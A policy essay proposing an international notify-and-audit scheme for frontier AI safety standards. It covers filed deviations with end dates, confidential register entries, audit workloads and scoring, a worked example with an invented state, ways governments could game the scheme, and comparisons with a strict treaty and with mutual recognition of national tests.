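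Even this short list would be hard to meet. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks, among them statutory powers for model access, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. Britain would therefore probably fail two of the four core standards today. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that only about a quarter had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

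New members would therefore get a transition period of, say, three years, with no extensions. States without a frontier developer could file a short declaration about incidents and promise to tell the other members if a developer set up there. The state could then ask the international body to monitor that developer, as Trager and colleagues propose.

### What a state files

A state could deviate from any other standard by filing a difference. The filing would give the reason, the developers affected, the substitute safeguard and an end date no more than two years away. Unlike an aviation filing, it would lapse on that date.

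A filed difference could also lapse early. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audit findings on AI companies list their assumptions and lose their validity automatically when an important one fails. The same rule would suit a filed difference. If a state's substitute safeguard were a testing institute and the institute lost its funding, the filing would lapse that day.

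Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that fixed time limits are easy to verify and well supported by precedent, but warns that interested parties can lobby for the outcome they want when a limit is about to expire. A company that benefits from a deviation would press its government to renew it. The scheme could allow one renewal on a new filing and require a two-thirds vote of the members for any further renewal.

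A state that files nothing would be claiming to comply with every standard. If auditors found a deviation, they would grade it one step worse than if the state had declared it. A state could still declare a deviation until the auditors announced a visit, much as banking regulators can correct their rules before a cut-off date. This would give a government that discovers its own mistake a reason to report it promptly.

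Assessors, rather than the state, would grade each deviation as negligible, limited, significant or severe. As in banking, they would judge how far the deviation weakens the standard's purpose, whatever the state's reasons for it, and would also grade all of a state's deviations together. They would consider any substitute safeguard, the share of frontier development affected and whether the possible harm is reversible. AI has no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio, so the grades would depend largely on judgement, and governments would lobby over them. Publishing the assessors' names and reasoning would let outsiders spot favouritism but wouldn't prevent it.

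### Public and confidential entries

The register would be public, except for details that would help an attacker. Aviation makes a similar exception. When ICAO proposed in 2013 to make information on differences easier to obtain, it left out the Annex on security.

Sharing details of security gaps among governments, as aviation does, would be riskier for AI, because foreign intelligence services are among those most likely to steal a model's weights. So the sensitive details should go only to a small team of auditors with security clearance. According to Trager and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, protects the secrets governments share with it by limiting access to a few staff, having them sign non-disclosure agreements and punishing leaks. Governments can also brief its director general in private.

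States might use the confidential part to hide embarrassing facts, as Mexico apparently did when it sealed its aviation audit records. Each public entry would therefore show whether the state had withheld anything, and the auditors could publish material they judged harmless.

### When auditors visit, and who they are

Auditors would visit states with frontier developers every two years, and sooner after a serious incident. A new model would trigger a short review of documents, followed by a visit if the model's abilities or safeguards had changed substantially. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mix for companies, with periodic assessments of things that change slowly, such as management, and extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents.

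The workload looks manageable. Suppose five states host frontier developers. A full audit takes 60 person-weeks, and each state also needs four document reviews a year at five person-weeks each and one incident audit at 30. The annual total is

5 × (60 ÷ 2 + 4 × 5 + 30) = 400 person-weeks

or about nine full-time people. More than 60% of that work would come from events rather than the calendar, so a budget based only on scheduled audits would run out early.

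The harder problem is finding auditors who don't depend on the governments or companies they assess. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) sets three conditions for independence: evaluators must be free to choose their methods and publish their conclusions, able to run and repeat the tests, and able to continue over time. The study found that in three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from annotating data to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. The new body would need its own budget for staff and computing power. If it borrowed them from members, a few rich states would probably end up running the audits.

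### A score that cannot hide a failure

The body would publish separate scores for rules, enforcement and results. The rules score would cover what a state's law requires. The enforcement score would cover whether its regulator has the staff and access it needs and uses its powers. Because serious accidents are too rare to serve as a measure of results, auditors would draw cases, such as incidents or security alerts, at random from developers' records and check whether the developer and the regulator had handled each one properly.

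Suppose a state gets these results:

| Part | Checks passed | Score | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 38 of 40 | 95% | May 2029 |
| Enforcement | 34 of 40 | 85% | May 2029 |
| Results | 13 of 20 | 65% | January 2028 |
| All checks | 85 of 100 | 85% | Mixed |
| **Core standards** | **3 of 4** | **Fail** | **May 2029** |

One of the six failed enforcement checks concerned the theft of model weights. The regulator had never inspected the developer's security, and the auditors found that a contractor could copy the weights unnoticed. The failure lowers the state's score by only one point out of 100, but it breaks a core standard, so the state fails. The scheme takes the minimum of the core results instead of their mean, so three passes (1) and one failure (0) give 0 instead of 0.75.

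The body would not publish the 85%, because newspapers and ministers would quote it and ignore the rest. The World Internet Conference found gaps that such an average would hide. About two thirds of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only about a fifth had them for mitigating risks and controlling how developers deploy models.

The evidence on results is 16 months older than the rest. Each score would expire after two years, and the body would then list the state as "not currently assessed". The results score is also imprecise, because auditors checked only 20 cases. The true rate could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower, so a rise from 65% to 75% at the next audit would be weak evidence of improvement.

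### Norvia files a difference

Norvia is an invented state with one frontier developer. It meets all four core standards. An ordinary standard requires testers who are independent of both the developer and its government to check every new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release. Norvia wants its own government institute to do this instead, and files the following difference:

| Field | Norvia's entry |
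|---|---|
| Rule in Norvia | The government's AI institute tests new models before release |
| Reason | No private tester in the country has security clearance |
| Developers affected | One company, for all its new frontier models |
| Substitute safeguard | Six weeks of testing, with a report to the regulator before release |
| End date | 24 months after filing |

A good government institute is a serious substitute for a private firm, and could well do better than an inexperienced one. Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

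Other members and outside researchers have 60 days to challenge the filing. Two governments point out that Norvia's institute can't demand access to a model. The regulator could, but it is a separate body and has never done so on the institute's behalf. The British institute shows that a substitute that depends on companies' goodwill can disappear because of a decision in another country. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the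 institute before release, and had reversed the request by October.

The assessors give Norvia's filing a provisional grade of "significant". Norvia responds in the fourth month by giving the institute a legal right of access, and the assessors improve the grade to "limited". They stop there because the ministry that runs the institute also promotes the country's AI industry.

In the ninth month the company releases a much more capable model. This triggers a document review, in which the auditors notice that the institute's test logs cover three weeks instead of six. They visit and find that the institute's staff are competent and can repeat their tests, but that the company had pressed for an early release and the institute gave way. The published summary also needed the company's approval. By the standards of Adan and colleagues, the institute can run tests but lacks full freedom to report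 what it finds.

The assessors conclude that they would still have graded three weeks of testing as a "limited" deviation if Norvia had declared it. Because Norvia claimed six weeks, they grade the deviation one step worse, as "significant".

The consequence affects only the company's frontier models. Other members stop accepting the institute's reports, so the company must pay independent testers before it can sell the new model in their markets. Aviation has a similar rule for pilots' licences that fall below ICAO's standards. A severe deviation or a failed core standard would let members bar the affected models from their markets. Trager and colleagues cite research showing that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. The penalty doesn't affect models that the company uses only in-house, so for those the scheme relies on the core standard that gives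 Norvia's regulator power over internal use.

The filing lapses after 24 months. Norvia can then let independent testers in or file again with a better substitute. If it does neither, it is claiming that independent testers now check every model, and the next audit will probably find that they don't. Because Norvia is invented, this example can't show whether a real government would reform at this point. The end date only ensures that Norvia has to decide again in public.

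### Four attacks

A government could try to defeat the scheme by filing differences from almost every standard. Suppose there are 80 ordinary standards and a state files 60 differences, each with a plausible reason and a vague substitute. The Chicago Convention would allow this. If filings had no consequences until they were graded, the state would benefit from the backlog it had created.

The scheme could reverse this incentive by letting other members treat a filing as significant until the assessors have graded it. Delay would then hurt the state that filed, so it would have a reason to file only the deviations it needs and explain them well. The assessors would begin with filings that affect frontier developers, and would also grade the combined effect of all 60, because many limited deviations could easily add up to a severe one.

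False declarations are harder to deal with. Let D be what it costs a state to declare a weak rule, F what it loses if auditors expose a false declaration, and p the chance that they do. If an undetected lie costs nothing, lying pays when

p × F < D

If a government loses 10 by declaring a deviation (D = 10) and 40 if it is caught lying (F = 40), it gains from lying when the chance of exposure is below 25%. Under an all-or-nothing certificate, it might lose 40 by admitting the deviation and 50 if caught lying, so lying would pay unless the chance of exposure were at least 80%. Mild consequences for declared deviations therefore allow a modest audit programme to deter lying, as well as pleasing reluctant governments.

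Auditors can raise p by using several kinds of evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the aim as making it difficult to lie without getting caught. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers several options, including systems that rely only on whistleblowers or only on intelligence agencies. Either source could tell auditors where to look, but neither would be enough for the scheme by itself, since a whistleblower may never come forward and a rival's intelligence service has its own reasons to make accusations.

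Some false claims would still go undetected. Evaluations can show that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes. States should therefore declare what their regulators require and have checked, rather than what their developers' models cannot do. Companies can also deceive both the regulator and the auditors. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

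The scheme has no good way to make a great power accept an audit. The founding agreement could at least guarantee seats on the governing board to the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The body could also list a state that refuses as "refused audit", and other members could then require independent tests before that state's companies sold models in their markets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that developers will dislike giving many institutes access in different ways and repeating the same evaluations. The companies might therefore lobby their own government to accept audits.

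All this may fail if other countries need that state's models more than it needs their markets. The state could also press its companies to refuse foreign testers, as the United States reportedly did with Britain's institute. That request was later reversed, but the reports don't establish that Britain's actions caused the reversal. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key state left even their stronger scheme, enforcement might break down or the scheme might not survive. Without one of the leading powers, the register could do little more than inform that country's public and legislature.

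Diluted standards are the most insidious threat because the register would still look healthy. If governments dislike filing differences, they can write standards so vague that nobody has to. A standard that required "appropriate testing in line with national practice" would produce no deviations, no bad grades and excellent scores. Governments could do this in good faith, since vague language is often the easiest way to reach agreement. Companies may prefer it too. Even the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the British institute does not seek to mandate requirements for developers, although it hopes its work will inform formal standards later.

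One defence is to test each standard before adopting it. Auditors would test the draft in three or four volunteer states and publish the results. If they could not describe evidence that would make a state fail, the draft would go back for revision. If every volunteer passed, the members would have to explain what they expected the standard to change. Such a standard may still be useful, because it can stop states from slipping backwards, but a rulebook from which no state ever deviates should arouse suspicion. Testing cannot stop governments that want a vague standard from voting to adopt it anyway. A minority that wanted a stricter version could agree one among themselves and use the same auditors.

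### The case for a strict treaty

The most serious alternative is an agreement that allows no exceptions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it could be done safely, which might take decades.

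The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips. Governments would restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

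The argument for such a treaty is strong if one accepts its premises. If one lapse anywhere could kill everyone, declaring an exception protects nobody. Inspectors could count chips and measure computing use without relying on immature tests of what a model can do. And if nobody knows when training will produce a dangerous system, it makes sense to stop well before that point. If Scher and colleagues are right, a notify-and-audit scheme would let work continue that ought to stop, even if it documented that work carefully.

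They are frank about the costs. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their powers of surveillance. They also acknowledge that the political will does not exist. The limits would be hard to maintain as well. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to

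16 ÷ 3³ = 0.6 chips

to block the same level of ability. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips, and it is the part that a democracy would probably find hardest to accept.

A treaty that allows no exceptions usually still lets states withdraw. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that they mainly covered what happens when a state wants to leave, and that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty. For an AI agreement, Finke recommends four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about that long. A government that cannot comply with one rule of a strict treaty has to break that rule or leave the treaty. Under a notify-and-audit scheme, it could file a difference for that rule and remain bound by the rest.

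The two designs overlap. The core standards are a small strict treaty within the flexible scheme, and members could add a limit on computing power to them. Scher and colleagues would also phase in their full agreement, starting with transparency and confidence-building, and a register of national rules could help in that first stage. But if the risk requires a halt, the flexible scheme would be a poor substitute.

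### The case for mutual recognition

A few states could instead agree to accept one another's tests. A developer whose model was tested in Britain could then sell it in Japan or Canada without repeating the tests. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) reports that the international network of AI safety institutes, formed in 2024, set out to promote mutual recognition of national risk assessments.

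This has practical advantages over a global scheme. It needs no new organisation, and it offers companies a benefit instead of threatening a penalty. The members could update their methods within months. Frontier developers are so concentrated that a handful of states could cover most of them.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compared three possible groups. It rated the eleven signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, who include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. It rated a worldwide group low on responsiveness and expertise but high on legitimacy. A group that included both the United States and China rated medium on responsiveness and legitimacy and high on expertise, and seemed best suited to procedures such as plans for responding to incidents. The three groups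 could work in parallel. Support for mutual recognition of results also extends beyond Western governments. A World Internet Conference report with co-leads in Beijing and Cambridge recommends starting with joint evaluations and gradually exploring mutual recognition.

Recognition depends on trust, which is a weakness because friendly governments may be slow to tell one another that their testing has deteriorated. If Norvia belonged to such a group, the others might well have accepted three weeks of testing without asking to see the logs. Members can also stop participating. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that the United States withdrew from the network's joint testing, and describes the network's coordinating role as "increasingly nominal" as a result. A group without China would also be unable to observe a large part of frontier development.

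Mutual recognition is still the easiest design for governments to start with, because a few willing institutes could begin without a treaty. They could make it more reliable by borrowing parts of the notify-and-audit scheme. Each member would publish its deviations with end dates, let the other members' auditors see its test records, and lose recognition for a particular kind of test if its practice fell short. Governments could then learn from real filings and audits before trying to negotiate a global agreement.
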